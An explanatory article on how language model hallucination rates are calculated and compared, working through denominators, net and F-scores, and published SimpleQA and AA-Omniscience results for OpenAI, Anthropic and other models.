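# Measuring language model hallucination rates: attempted answers, abstention and comparability

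## What a hallucination rate counts

A language model hallucination is a false answer or claim that a model gives as fact. A model asked for the birthday of someone whom its training data mentioned once, in an obituary, may well name a date with no sign of doubt. If it is guessing, 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) call such outputs "confident, plausible falsehoods" in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. To get a hallucination rate, a tester puts many questions to the model, counts the false answers and divides by a total. Developers and outside testers have published rates for the same model that range from a few per cent to over 80 per cent. Some of that spread comes from different questions and mistakes in grading, but much of it arises because testers divide by different totals and disagree about how to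 treat "I don't know".

They also check answers against different things. If a user attaches a company report that gives a profit of $82 million and the model's summary gives $28 million, the summary is wrong against the document, whatever the company really earned. A wrong date for a battle is an error against the world. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) follows an earlier survey in calling errors against the world "factuality errors" and errors against a supplied text or instruction "faithfulness errors". *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination more narrowly, as output that conflicts with the user's text or with the model's own training data. Under this definition, a model that repeats a mistake from its training data makes a factual error but does not hallucinate. The distinction is defensible but hard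 to apply, because outsiders can rarely search the training data, and *HalluLens* itself uses Wikipedia as a stand-in for it. The length of the answer matters too. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) restricts its benchmark, SimpleQA, to short questions with one indisputable answer, because a long answer can hold dozens of claims, some true and some false, and testers then have to count claims instead of answers. The paper leaves open whether a model that is reliable in short answers is also reliable in long ones.

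Short factual questions are usually asked closed-book. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) explain the term in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?* by analogy with exams. In a reading-comprehension test, the model receives a passage that contains the answer. In an open-book test, it can search an outside collection of documents. In a closed-book test, it receives only the question and has to rely on what training stored in its parameters, the numbers that make up the model. A closed-book error rate therefore measures what the model has learned and whether it abstains when it hasn't learned the answer. It poorly predicts how often the same model errs in a product that searches the web.

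Many of the models now tested this way are reasoning models. Their developers have trained them to work through a problem at length before answering, using reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. In a closed-book test, this reasoning doesn't give the model any new documents. It may help the model recall a fact or detect inconsistencies among its guesses, but the grader compares only the final answer with the reference answer.

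### Four outcomes

The grader is usually another language model and sometimes a person. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark of 6,000 closed-book questions, have it sort every response into one of four classes. One of their questions asks for the higher heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8, and the responses fall out as follows:

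- **Correct (c):** "24.8".
- **Partially correct (p):** "25", which is accurate but lacks the detail that the question asks for.
- **Incorrect (i):** "28.0".
- **Abstained (a):** a response that gives no answer, for example that the model is not certain of the value without checking a table. Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Know Your Limits*, a survey of the subject, define abstention as a model's refusal to provide an answer; graders often label it "not attempted".

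The letters stand for the number of responses in each class, and together they add up to the number of questions, N.

The boundaries between the classes are not always clear. Wei and colleagues have no class for partial answers, and they count a response that contradicts the reference answer as incorrect even if the model hedges the contradiction. In one of their examples, the response names the right footballer but is graded incorrect because it adds that another man may have scored too, though the speaker is "not totally sure". Jackson and colleagues give their grader a similar case, on who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in epistemology. The right answer is Carl Ginet. The sample response professes not to know and adds that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet, and the grader's instructions class it as an abstention. Under Wei and colleagues' SimpleQA rule,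 it would probably be an error. Two careful teams can therefore get different values of i from identical text, even before choosing a denominator. Kalai and colleagues, who sort responses into correct, incorrect and abstained, call that split "deliberately simple" and would like evaluations to handle phrases such as "I would guess".

### From counts to rates

Accuracy is c / N, the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. For a user, it is the chance of getting the right answer to a question. A wrong answer and an abstention lower it equally.

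The attempt rate, (c + p + i) / N, is the share of questions the model answers, correctly or not. Researchers who study selective prediction, in which a system may decline to answer, usually call it coverage.

Three error rates are in common use. Each divides the number of wrong answers, i, by a different total, and each fits a different point in the user's interaction with the model.

- **The error rate over all questions** is i / N. The user is about to ask something and wants to know the chance of coming away with a false answer.
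- **The error rate over attempted answers** is i / (c + p + i). The user has an answer on the screen and wants to know the chance that it is false.
- **The error rate over non-correct responses** is i / (p + i + a). The user supposes that the model does not have the right answer, and wants to know how often it will then state a false one instead of a partial answer or an admission of ignorance.

Papers have used "hallucination rate" for three different ratios. Şenol (2026), in *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, divides errors by all questions. Bang and colleagues divide errors by attempted answers, specifying "when not refused". Jackson and colleagues divide errors by non-correct responses, as does *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of memory in healthcare assistants.

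The net score combines right and wrong answers in a single figure, (c − i) / N. A correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer costs one, and an abstention or a partial answer earns nothing. It is positive when right answers outnumber wrong ones, which is what a user should care about if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good. A model that abstains from every question scores zero, the same as a model that is right half the time and wrong the other half. (Wei and colleagues offer another single figure, the F-score, an average of accuracy and of the share of attempted answers that are correct.)

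Suppose two models take the same test of 100 questions, and no answer is partially correct. A cautious model gives 30 correct answers and 20 wrong ones and abstains 50 times. A bold model gives 50 correct answers and 45 wrong ones and abstains 5 times.

| Measure | Cautious model | Bold model | Better figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 30% | 50% | Bold |
| Attempt rate | 50% | 95% | Bold |
| Error rate over all questions | 20% | 45% | Cautious |
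| Error rate over attempted answers | 40% | 47.4% | Cautious |
| Error rate over non-correct responses | 28.6% | 90% | Cautious |
| Net score (× 100) | +10 | +5 | Cautious |

The bold model ranks first on accuracy and last on every error rate. The error rates are all arithmetically correct, but the gap between the two models varies widely with the denominator. As a share of all questions, the bold model's hallucinations are a little over twice as frequent as the cautious model's. As a share of non-correct responses they are three times as frequent, and as a share of attempted answers the two models are fairly close.

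The ranking by net score depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If a wrong answer lost half a point, an option that Jackson and colleagues raise for a future version of their index, the cautious model would score 20 and the bold one 27.5, reversing their order. The two models tie at a penalty of 0.8 points. With the usual penalty of one point, as Kalai and colleagues note, answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 50% likely to be right. This break-even probability is called the correctness threshold.

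The error rate over non-correct responses is the easiest to misread, because its denominator shrinks as a model answers more questions correctly. A third model that gets 90 questions right, gets 9 wrong and abstains once has a rate of 9 out of 10, or 90%. The bold model has the same rate, although the third model gives only a fifth as many false answers. The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining when it fails to answer correctly, so it doesn't show how often the model fails.

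Şenol points out that the error rate over all questions equals the attempt rate multiplied by the error rate over attempted answers. The cautious model attempts 50% of questions and gets 40% of those wrong, so its error rate over all questions is 20%. Dividing that rate by the share of questions the model did not answer correctly gives the error rate over non-correct responses (20 / 70, or 28.6%). A reader cannot calculate any of the other measures from a hallucination rate alone. Accuracy and the attempt rate together are enough to calculate the rest if there are no partial answers, because every attempted answer that is not correct is then wrong.

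### The trade-off curve

A model's caution can change while its knowledge stays the same. For example, a developer can attach a confidence score to each answer and withhold any answer that scores below a threshold. Raising the threshold makes the model answer fewer questions and, if its confidence scores correlate with correctness, lowers the share of its answers that are wrong. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this approach to Chow's 1970 work on when a classifier should reject a case, and to El-Yaniv and Wiener, who in 2010 framed it as a trade-off between risk (the error rate over attempted answers) and coverage.

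Here is the bold model again, with invented figures for what happens as its developer raises the threshold.

| Questions attempted | Correct | Wrong | Error rate over attempted answers | Error rate over non-correct responses | Net score (× 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 50 | 45 | 47.4% | 90% | +5 |
| 70 | 44 | 26 | 37.1% | 46.4% | +18 |
| 50 | 38 | 12 | 24% | 19.4% | +26 |
| 20 | 18 | 2 | 10% | 2.4% | +16 |

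Every row describes the same model with the same knowledge. A plot of the error rate over attempted answers against the attempt rate puts all the rows on one curve, and a published figure is a single point on it. As the developer withholds more answers, the net score rises at first because most of the newly withheld answers are wrong, then falls once most of them are right.

The third row also reverses the comparison with the cautious model. When both attempt 50 questions, the bold model gives 12 wrong answers and the cautious model 20. On these figures, the bold model can answer more questions correctly and is better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. It looked worse on all the error rates only because it answered almost everything. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with two more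 extreme, imaginary models. The first answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while the second answers 80% and gets 90% right. Wrong answers make up 0.05% of all questions for the first and 8% for the second, yet the second might do just as well if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about. The paper proposes comparing models at the same attempt rate.

They also warn that withholding answers at random lowers the error rate over all questions without improving any decision about when to answer. If the bold model withheld 45 of its 95 answers at random, it would be left with about 26 right and 24 wrong. Its error rate over all questions would drop from 45% to 24%, and its rate over non-correct responses from 90% to about 32%. The error rate over attempted answers would stay at 47%, which is a good reason to prefer it for judging whether a model abstains on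 the right questions. However, a model can bring that rate down to zero by answering only one question that it is sure of, and Terven and colleagues note that the rate is undefined for a model that always abstains.

Testers can match two models' attempt rates only if they can adjust the threshold for answering, and a finished model often has no adjustable threshold. Zhang and colleagues observe that a model that learned when to abstain during training has one built-in attempt rate, which prompting does little to change. A tester comparing two such models therefore has only one attempt rate and one error rate for each, and can't see how each model's error rate would change if it attempted more or fewer questions. If one model attempts more questions and also has a lower error rate among its attempts, it did better on that test. If it attempts more and has a higher error rate, like the bold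 model at its original setting, the tester can't determine from these results which model is better at knowing when to answer.

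## SimpleQA: two OpenAI models ranked in opposite orders

OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 (a report on how a new model did in testing) includes SimpleQA results for two small reasoning models that differ much as the bold and the cautious model do. The older model, o4-mini, answered nearly every question, while the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained from about half. o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy but a much higher error rate. Wei and colleagues built SimpleQA at OpenAI in 2024, and the way they chose its questions limits what its error rates can mean.

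### Questions selected for errors

SimpleQA has 4,326 short questions. One asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno), and another asks on what date Carrie Underwood's album "Cry Pretty" was certified Gold (October 23, 2018). Human writers, whom Wei and colleagues call AI trainers, browsed the web and wrote the questions. Each answer had to stay the same over time and be findable by the end of 2023, and a second trainer had to reach it independently. About a third of the answers are dates and a quarter are people, so a blind guess is rarely right. The researchers estimate that about 3% of the questions are faulty.

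The rule that matters most for error rates applied earlier, while trainers were writing the questions. For each question, the trainer marked responses from four OpenAI models as correct, incorrect or not attempted. If no response was incorrect, the trainer had to drop the question and write another. For most of the project, all four models were versions of GPT-4. Towards the end, the researchers swapped one for the weaker GPT-3.5, which let in slightly easier questions and so made the test more informative about small models.

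There was a good reason for this rule, since older question sets such as TriviaQA had become too easy to distinguish between the leading models. But the rule removes the questions that models handle well. Suppose trainers draft 1,000 questions, and the four models answer 900 of them without an error. A later model then gets 10 of those 900 wrong, and 50 of the other 100. Its error rate is 6% on the full draft and 50% on the benchmark, which contains only those 100 questions. Wei and colleagues don't report how many questions their trainers dropped, so nobody can convert a SimpleQA error rate back into a rate for the full draft.

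Even the full draft would not have represented ordinary use well. The trainers picked facts that are easy to grade rather than facts people often ask about, and OpenAI notes that ChatGPT searches the web by default. Models given search tools scored almost perfectly on *SimpleQA Verified*, a cleaned-up version of the benchmark (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025). A 75% error rate on SimpleQA therefore can't be used to estimate, even roughly, how often a user of the same model will get a false answer.

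Comparisons between models are more reliable, because every model gets the same questions. The selected questions might be especially hard for OpenAI's models, so Wei and colleagues also tested Anthropic's Claude models. The best of these got 28.9% right, against 38.2% for GPT-4o. The questions do seem to be hard for models in general, though this check doesn't show how much the selection lowered the scores of OpenAI's models. The selection also favors cautious models, because abstaining on easy questions loses correct answers, and the trainers had removed many of the easy questions.

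SimpleQA's grader, a ChatGPT model, has no label for partial answers, so it can mark an incomplete response as either incorrect or not attempted. If the question asks for the names of Barack Obama's children, "Malia" alone counts as incorrect, but a response that names Malia and expresses uncertainty about the other daughter counts as not attempted. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses and disagreed with the grader on two.

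### Similar accuracy, three times the errors

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses the two models to argue that scoring by accuracy rewards guessing. It reports that gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% of questions correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%. The corresponding figures for o4-mini are 24%, 75% and 1%. The other measures can be calculated from these percentages.

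| Measure | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 22% | 24% |
| Attempt rate | 48% | 99% |
| Error rate over all questions | 26% | 75% |
| Error rate over attempted answers | 26 / 48 = 54.2% | 75 / 99 = 75.8% |
| Error rate over non-correct responses | 26 / 78 = 33.3% | 75 / 76 = 98.7% |
| Net score (× 100) | 22 − 26 = −4 | 24 − 75 = −51 |

Only accuracy ranks o4-mini higher; gpt-5-thinking-mini does better on all three error rates and the net score. The gap in error rates depends heavily on the denominator. Compared with gpt-5-thinking-mini, o4-mini's error rate is 1.4 times as high over attempted answers, and about three times as high over all questions or over non-correct responses.

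In the system card, OpenAI uses "hallucination rate" to mean the error rate over all questions, even though it describes SimpleQA as a test that "measures model accuracy for attempted answers". If the card's percentages covered only attempted answers, the shares of right and wrong answers would add up to 100%, but for gpt-5-thinking-mini they add up to 48%.

On the full benchmark, o4-mini gave roughly 90 more right answers than gpt-5-thinking-mini and roughly 2,100 more wrong ones. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses L points, the two models tie when 22 − 26L = 24 − 75L, which gives L of about 0.04. Anyone who thinks a wrong answer does more than a twenty-fifth as much harm as a right answer does good should therefore prefer gpt-5-thinking-mini on this test.

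Both net scores are negative, so a model that abstained from all 4,326 questions would have scored higher than either. The questions were chosen because models had got them wrong, so this result is much less surprising than it would be on a sample of everyday questions.

If o4-mini withheld answers at random until it attempted only 48% of the questions, as gpt-5-thinking-mini does, it would answer about 12% of all questions correctly and 36% incorrectly, compared with 22% and 26% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. To match the newer model, o4-mini would have to withhold 51 of every 99 answers and lose only 2 correct ones. SimpleQA records a single attempt rate for each model, so it can't show whether o4-mini could do that, or whether gpt-5-thinking-mini is better at choosing which questions to answer. The higher accuracy of o4-mini under ordinary prompts probably comes from guessing more often rather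 than from greater knowledge, because gpt-5-thinking-mini was more accurate when Kalai and colleagues told both models to guess.

Accuracy alone does not show these differences. OpenAI's *simple-evals*, a public collection of test code and results that the company updated until July 2025, reports only accuracy for SimpleQA: 9.5% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.6% for o1-mini, an early reasoning model. Wei and colleagues' fuller 2024 results also give the two models similar accuracy (8.6% and 8.1%), but they show that GPT-4o-mini answers 90.5% of all questions incorrectly, compared with 63.4% for o1-mini. The pattern in the 2025 comparison was therefore already present when the benchmark came out.

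### The F-score and guessing

Wei and colleagues did not intend accuracy to stand alone. Their single-figure summary is the F-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy and of the share of attempted answers that are correct. A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two inputs, so a model can't score well by answering only a few questions that it is sure of, or by answering everything badly. With c correct answers, N questions and A attempts, the two inputs are c / N and c / A, and the formula simplifies:

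F = 2 / (N/c + A/c) = 2c / (N + A)

This gives 44 / 148, or 29.7%, for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 48 / 199, or 24.1%, for o4-mini. The newer model ranks first by F-score, as it does by error rate, but its F-score lead is under six points.

It still rewards a good deal of guessing. Take a model that is about to abstain from a question, and suppose that its best guess has a probability q of being right. If it guesses, A rises by one whatever happens, and c rises by q on average. The expected score after the guess is (2c + 2q) / (N + A + 1), and guessing pays if that is greater than 2c / (N + A). Multiplying out both sides and cancelling the common terms leaves

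q > c / (N + A) = F / 2

A guess raises the expected F-score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. The break-even chance is therefore 50% only for a perfect model, with an F-score of 100%, and is far lower for real models. In an appendix, Wei and colleagues prove the weaker statement that a guess with at least an even chance of being right always helps, and they credit Adam Kalai with pointing out the problem. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) derived the general rule ten years earlier for programs that sort items into two classes. If the program's probabilities are accurate, the best threshold is half the best F-score it can reach.

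The break-even chance is 14.9% for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 12.1% for o4-mini. If gpt-5-thinking-mini answered every question it had abstained from, with a 20% chance of being right on each, it would add 10.4 right answers and 41.6 wrong ones per 100 questions. Its F-score would rise from 29.7% to 32.4%, while its error rate over all questions would rise from 26% to 67.6% and its net score would fall from −4 to −35.2. With a 10% chance on each question, its F-score would fall to 27.2%. Unlike accuracy, the F-score therefore discourages guesses that are very unlikely to be right, such as a random birthday.

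The break-even chance also falls as a model's F-score falls, so the F-score discourages guessing least in the weakest models. GPT-4o-mini, with an F-score of 8.6% in 2024, would have gained from any guess with more than a 4.3% chance of being right.

The F-score and the net score can rank real models in opposite orders too. In the 2024 results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right and 36.1% wrong, and GPT-4o got 38.2% right and 60.8% wrong. GPT-4o has the higher F-score, 38.4% to 35.0%, but Claude has the higher net score, −7.2 to −22.6. Wei and colleagues describe a fixed penalty for wrong answers as the option without a loophole, but say the choice of its size is somewhat arbitrary. That is true, but the F-score also contains a penalty, which is harder to see and changes from model to model.

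### A second run of the same test

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, reran SimpleQA on both models for their 2026 paper in *Nature*. They used OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many developers' models, with its default settings. GPT-4.1 graded the responses, and each figure is an average over two responses per question. The newer model, which they call GPT-5-mini, got 16.0% of questions right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on 63.2%. o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and abstained on 2.6%. The changes below are in percentage points from OpenAI's 2025 figures, rounded because OpenAI published whole percentages.

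| Measure | GPT-5-mini | Change | o4-mini | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.0% | −6 | 20.6% | −3 |
| Attempt rate | 36.8% | −11 | 97.4% | −2 |
| Error rate over all questions | 20.8% | −5 | 76.8% | +2 |
| Error rate over attempted answers | 56.5% | +2 | 78.9% | +3 |
| Error rate over non-correct responses | 24.8% | −9 | 96.7% | −2 |
| Net score (× 100) | −4.8 | −1 | −56.2 | −5 |
| F-score | 23.4% | −6 | 20.9% | −3 |

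The two models rank in the same order as before on every measure. o4-mini is still a little more accurate and still gives several times as many wrong answers as the other model (nearly four times as many in this run, compared with about three times before). The individual figures are less stable. With 4,326 questions, chance alone would typically change them by less than a percentage point between runs, so it can't explain a fall of 6 points in accuracy or 11 in the attempt rate.

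The new figures for GPT-5-mini also show how a change can look like progress on one measure and not on another. Its error rate over non-correct responses fell from 33.3% to 24.8%, which could be reported as a quarter fewer hallucinations. Yet its attempted answers were no more reliable than before, and they would have been if the model had withheld its weakest ones. Right answers fell by 6.0 points and wrong ones by 5.2, which is about what random withholding would produce. Something other than a sensible increase in caution must have changed between the runs.

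It is hard to establish what that was. In the GPT-5 system card's passage on SimpleQA, OpenAI says that the models had no web access but does not give the prompt, the grader or the amount of reasoning allowed. Other published results for o4-mini narrow the possibilities a little. They come from OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (April 2025), *simple-evals*, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

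| Results for o4-mini | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 and o4-mini card, April 2025 | 20% | 79% | 1% |
| OpenAI, *simple-evals*, by July 2025 | 20.2% | not given | not given |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss card, August 2025 | 23.4% | 75.0% | 1.6% |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 card, August 2025 | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| Kalai and colleagues, 2026 | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

The two results from August 2025 differ from the other three. Haas and colleagues tested both models on the original SimpleQA as well as on their own version. Their results imply F-scores on the original of 23.5% for GPT-5-mini and 20.5% for o4-mini, within half a point of the scores from the *Nature* run and well below the 29.7% and 24.1% from OpenAI's August figures. Both outside runs used the versions of the models that OpenAI sells to developers, with default settings and GPT-4.1 as the grader. Their agreement suggests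 that SimpleQA scores are reproducible when testers use the same set-up, and that some difference in OpenAI's August set-up raised its scores.

The amount of reasoning probably doesn't explain o4-mini's results, since its accuracy in *simple-evals* is 20.2% at both the low and default settings and 19.3% at the high one. The prompt is a more likely cause, as OpenAI warns in the same source that results are sensitive to it. The model may also have changed. OpenAI says in the April card that its comparison figures for models already in use come from their latest versions and may differ slightly from those published at launch. The grader could matter most for GPT-5-mini, which often abstains, because Haas and colleagues found that SimpleQA's grader tends to be inconsistent about whether a hedged response or a soft refusal counts as an attempt.

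An unexplained shift of 3 to 6 points is much smaller than the gap between the two models' error rates, which is about 50 points in both runs, but larger than the gap in accuracy that OpenAI reported. A reader who compared gpt-5-thinking-mini's 22% accuracy in the August card with o4-mini's 20% in the April card would conclude that the newer model was more accurate, although o4-mini had the higher accuracy each time a team ran both models side by side under ordinary prompts.

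## AA-Omniscience: the error rate among questions a model did not get right

In April 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) that GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions on AA-Omniscience correctly, the highest share so far, and had a hallucination rate of 86%. Both figures can be true because the hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among only the questions the model did not get right. GPT-5.5 answered about 37% of all the questions wrongly.

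### A test written by a model

Jackson and colleagues, who work at the company, used an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 instead of human question writers. The agent wrote questions from facts in authoritative sources, such as official documentation, then filtered and revised them. The original set had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. These domains account for 44% of US wages, so the test is closer to professional work than SimpleQA, which includes questions about awards and album certifications.

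The agent narrowed the question "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?", which has many right answers, to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It dropped a question about the date of the last change to the Python 3.13 documentation because the question tested knowledge of a source rather than of programming. Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert could answer, and they tried the questions on models from many developers to keep the set hard. The error rate on AA-Omniscience, like the one on SimpleQA, is therefore measured on questions selected for difficulty. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5's part in writing the questions could favor models of the same family. Fewer than 2% of the questions first became answerable in 2025, so few depend on recent events.

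Models answer without search or other tools. The prompt asks for just the answer and tells the model to say so if it doesn't know, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". It does not mention that a wrong answer subtracts a full point from the net score, so each model applies its own standard for how confident it must be to answer.

Jackson and colleagues compared four models with human grading to choose a grader that sorts responses into the four classes. They picked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which agreed with people more often than GPT-5 did. The grader's instructions are weakest at separating partially correct answers from correct and incorrect ones. Under these instructions, "100.2 million" is correct if the reference answer is "100 million", but "28.1 million" is only partially correct if the reference answer is 28 (in millions), and "1.5" is incorrect for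 the version number 1.5.0.

The researchers run the test once per model. When they repeated it ten times for a sample of models, the standard deviation of the net score stayed below 0.005, presumably on a scale from −1 to 1. That would be half a point on the published scale from −100 to 100.

### What a rate of 86% means

The share of all questions that a model answers wrongly follows from its accuracy and its hallucination rate:

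wrong answers / all questions = hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy)

This calculation works only if both figures come from the same configuration. Artificial Analysis tested GPT-5.5 at five levels of reasoning effort, and a leaderboard can list each level as a separate entry. The 57% accuracy and the 86% error rate among the remaining questions both come from the highest level, "xhigh". At that level, the model answered 37% of all questions wrongly (0.86 × 43%), so its net score was about 57 − 37 = 20.

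On the remaining 6% of questions, GPT-5.5 either abstained or gave a partially correct answer. If it abstained on all of them, it attempted 94% of the questions and got 39% of those wrong. If it gave partial answers to all of them, it attempted every question and got 37% wrong. The 86% reflects how rarely GPT-5.5 abstained when it did not have the right answer, not the share of its answers that were false.

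The same announcement gives Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview a rate of 50%. It doesn't give that model's accuracy, but anyone who has the net score can recover it:

accuracy = (net score + hallucination rate) / (1 + hallucination rate)

Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in June that a newer model scored 40, 7 points more than Gemini, so Gemini's net score was 33. Its accuracy was therefore about 55%, and it answered about 22% of all questions wrongly. It got nearly as many questions right as GPT-5.5 and gave about 15 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions.

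### The 2025 launch results, recomputed

Jackson and colleagues tested 36 models for the launch in November 2025. The first two columns below are published figures, and the other three are calculated from them. The error rate over attempted answers is an upper limit because the calculation assumes that no answers were partially correct.

| Model | Accuracy | Error rate over non-correct responses | Error rate over all questions | Error rate over attempted answers | Net score (× 100) |
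|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 30.7% | 46.0% | +5.3 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39.0% | 50.0% | 0.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 21.8% | 57.7% | −5.8 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49.4% | 55.9% | −10.4 |

The published net score for Claude 4.1 Opus is 4.8, so rounding the inputs shifts the results by about half a point. Grok 4's net score should be just above zero, because it is one of only three models with more right answers than wrong ones.

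Grok 4 and GPT-5 have the same accuracy, so their published rates are a fair comparison: both are divided by the same number of non-correct responses. GPT-5's higher rate therefore means it gave more wrong answers. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, is harder to rank. It has by far the lowest rate of the four and gives the fewest wrong answers, but it also gives far fewer right answers than Grok 4 (16% against 39%) and has a worse net score.

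When Haiku does answer, its answers appear slightly less reliable than Grok 4's. The table's figure of 57.7% for the share of Haiku's attempted answers that were wrong is too high, because it leaves out partial answers. Haiku's right and wrong answers add up to 38% of the questions. The lowest attempt rate of any model was 42% and the next lowest was 65%, so Haiku is almost certainly the model at 42%. In that case, it gave partial answers to about 4% of the questions, and 52% of its attempted answers were wrong. Grok 4's figure must be below 50%, since it had more right answers than wrong ones.

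The launch announcement by Jackson and colleagues described Haiku's rate as over three times lower than GPT-5's. (The announcement gives Haiku's rate as 28% in one place and 26% in another; the paper has 26%.) Haiku abstained much more often than GPT-5, but the answers it did give were about as likely to be wrong. Haiku got 52% of its attempted answers wrong, and GPT-5 got between 49% and 56% wrong, depending on how many were partial.

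Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that abstained from every question would have had a net score of zero and come fourth among the 36 models. They add that no model did this, since the highest abstention rate was 58%.

The overall scores also don't show the large differences between subjects. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences, GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. The smaller Grok 4 Fast ranked sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics.

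### When the rate rises and the net score improves

A new model can have a higher hallucination rate than its predecessor and still have a better net score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, is an example. According to Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026), the model's accuracy was 7 points higher than Claude Opus 4.8's, and its hallucination rate was 14 points higher, at 50%. Artificial Analysis commented that Opus 5 "answers more often when uncertain".

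Opus 4.8 had a net score of 27 and a rate of 36%, which implies an accuracy of about 46%. The other figures can be calculated from these. Where the table gives a rate over attempted answers, the calculation again assumes that no answers were partially correct.

| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 46% | 53% |
| Error rate over all questions | 19% | 23% |
| Abstained or partially correct | 34% | 23% |
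| Error rate over non-correct responses | 36% | 50% |
| Error rate over attempted answers | 29% | 30% |
| Net score (× 100) | 27 | 30 |

Per 100 questions, Opus 5 gave about 7 more right answers and 4 more wrong ones than Opus 4.8, so its net score rose. The share of its answers that were wrong barely changed. The rise in net score does not depend on the exact accuracy of Opus 4.8. If accuracy rises by 7 points and the error rate among questions not answered correctly rises from 36% to 50%, the net score improves whenever the older model's accuracy is above 25%.

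Some of the rise in the rate comes from the smaller denominator rather than from additional errors. If Opus 5 had given as many wrong answers as Opus 4.8, its greater accuracy alone would have raised the rate from 36% to 41%.

Anthropic's larger Claude Fable models show the effect at higher accuracy. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported an accuracy of 67.2% and a rate of 72.6% for Claude Fable 5.1, compared with 65.4% and 63.6% for Claude Fable 5. The rate rose by nine points, but the change in the number of answers was small. Per 1,000 questions, Fable 5.1 gave about 18 more right answers and 18 more wrong ones, so both models have a net score of about 43. A user for whom a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good should slightly prefer the older model.

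### Three graders and two sets of questions

For Fable 5.1 the company also published the attempt rate, 93.4%, which is enough to work out all four outcomes. The model got 67.2% of questions right and 23.8% wrong, gave partial answers to 2.4% and abstained on 6.6%. At high accuracy the denominator is small, so a few disputed grades can move the hallucination rate by several points. Marking all the partial answers as wrong would have raised the rate from 72.6% to 79.9%. Marking them all as correct would also have raised it, to 78.3%, because they would have dropped out of the denominator.

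This makes changes of grader important, and there have been two. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* records that Gemini 3 Flash Preview replaced the original grader in the first half of 2026, after the older model was deprecated, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna replaced Gemini in August. The questions stayed the same. Fable 5 had a net score of 40 at its launch in June, but 43 on Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard after the August change. That difference is much larger than the roughly half a point they had found between repeated runs.

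The figures for Opus 5 changed more. In July, its published rate was 50% and its implied accuracy was about 53%. The later leaderboard gives an accuracy of 61% and a net score of 37, which together imply a rate of about 62%. The grader may not be the only cause, because in July the company had set up the test so that Opus 4.8 could answer questions that Anthropic's safety filters blocked, and the later entry has no note of this. Still, a reader who compared Opus 5's July rate with another model's September rate could easily have ranked the two wrongly.

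In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the questions as well. Version 1.1 has 3,000 of them, down from 6,000. The company removed saturated questions, which no longer separated the models, and the 600 that it had published with the first version. It also added new questions and corrected ambiguous or faulty ones. It warns that scores are "not directly comparable with v1". (The current grader is two months older than version 1.1, so version 1 scores from September share a grader with the new ones, while those from before August differ in both grader and questions.)

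Most models have lower net scores on version 1.1. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* attributes this to the change of questions, not to any decline in the models. To see the effect of dropping easy questions, suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 30 wrong, and abstains on 10. The tester then removes 20 of the questions it got right.

| Measure | 100 questions | 80 questions |
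|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 50% |
| Error rate over all questions | 30% | 37.5% |
| Error rate over attempted answers | 33.3% | 42.9% |
| Error rate over non-correct responses | 75% | 75% |
| Net score (× 100) | +30 | +12.5 |

Adding or removing easy questions that the model gets right changes every other figure in the table, but not the error rate over non-correct responses, which excludes those questions. This is the best argument for the measure. Changes to questions that the model gets wrong or abstains on can still affect the rate, so the new and corrected questions in version 1.1 could move it in either direction. Net scores generally fell on version 1.1, but Fable 5.1's rose from about 43 to 46.

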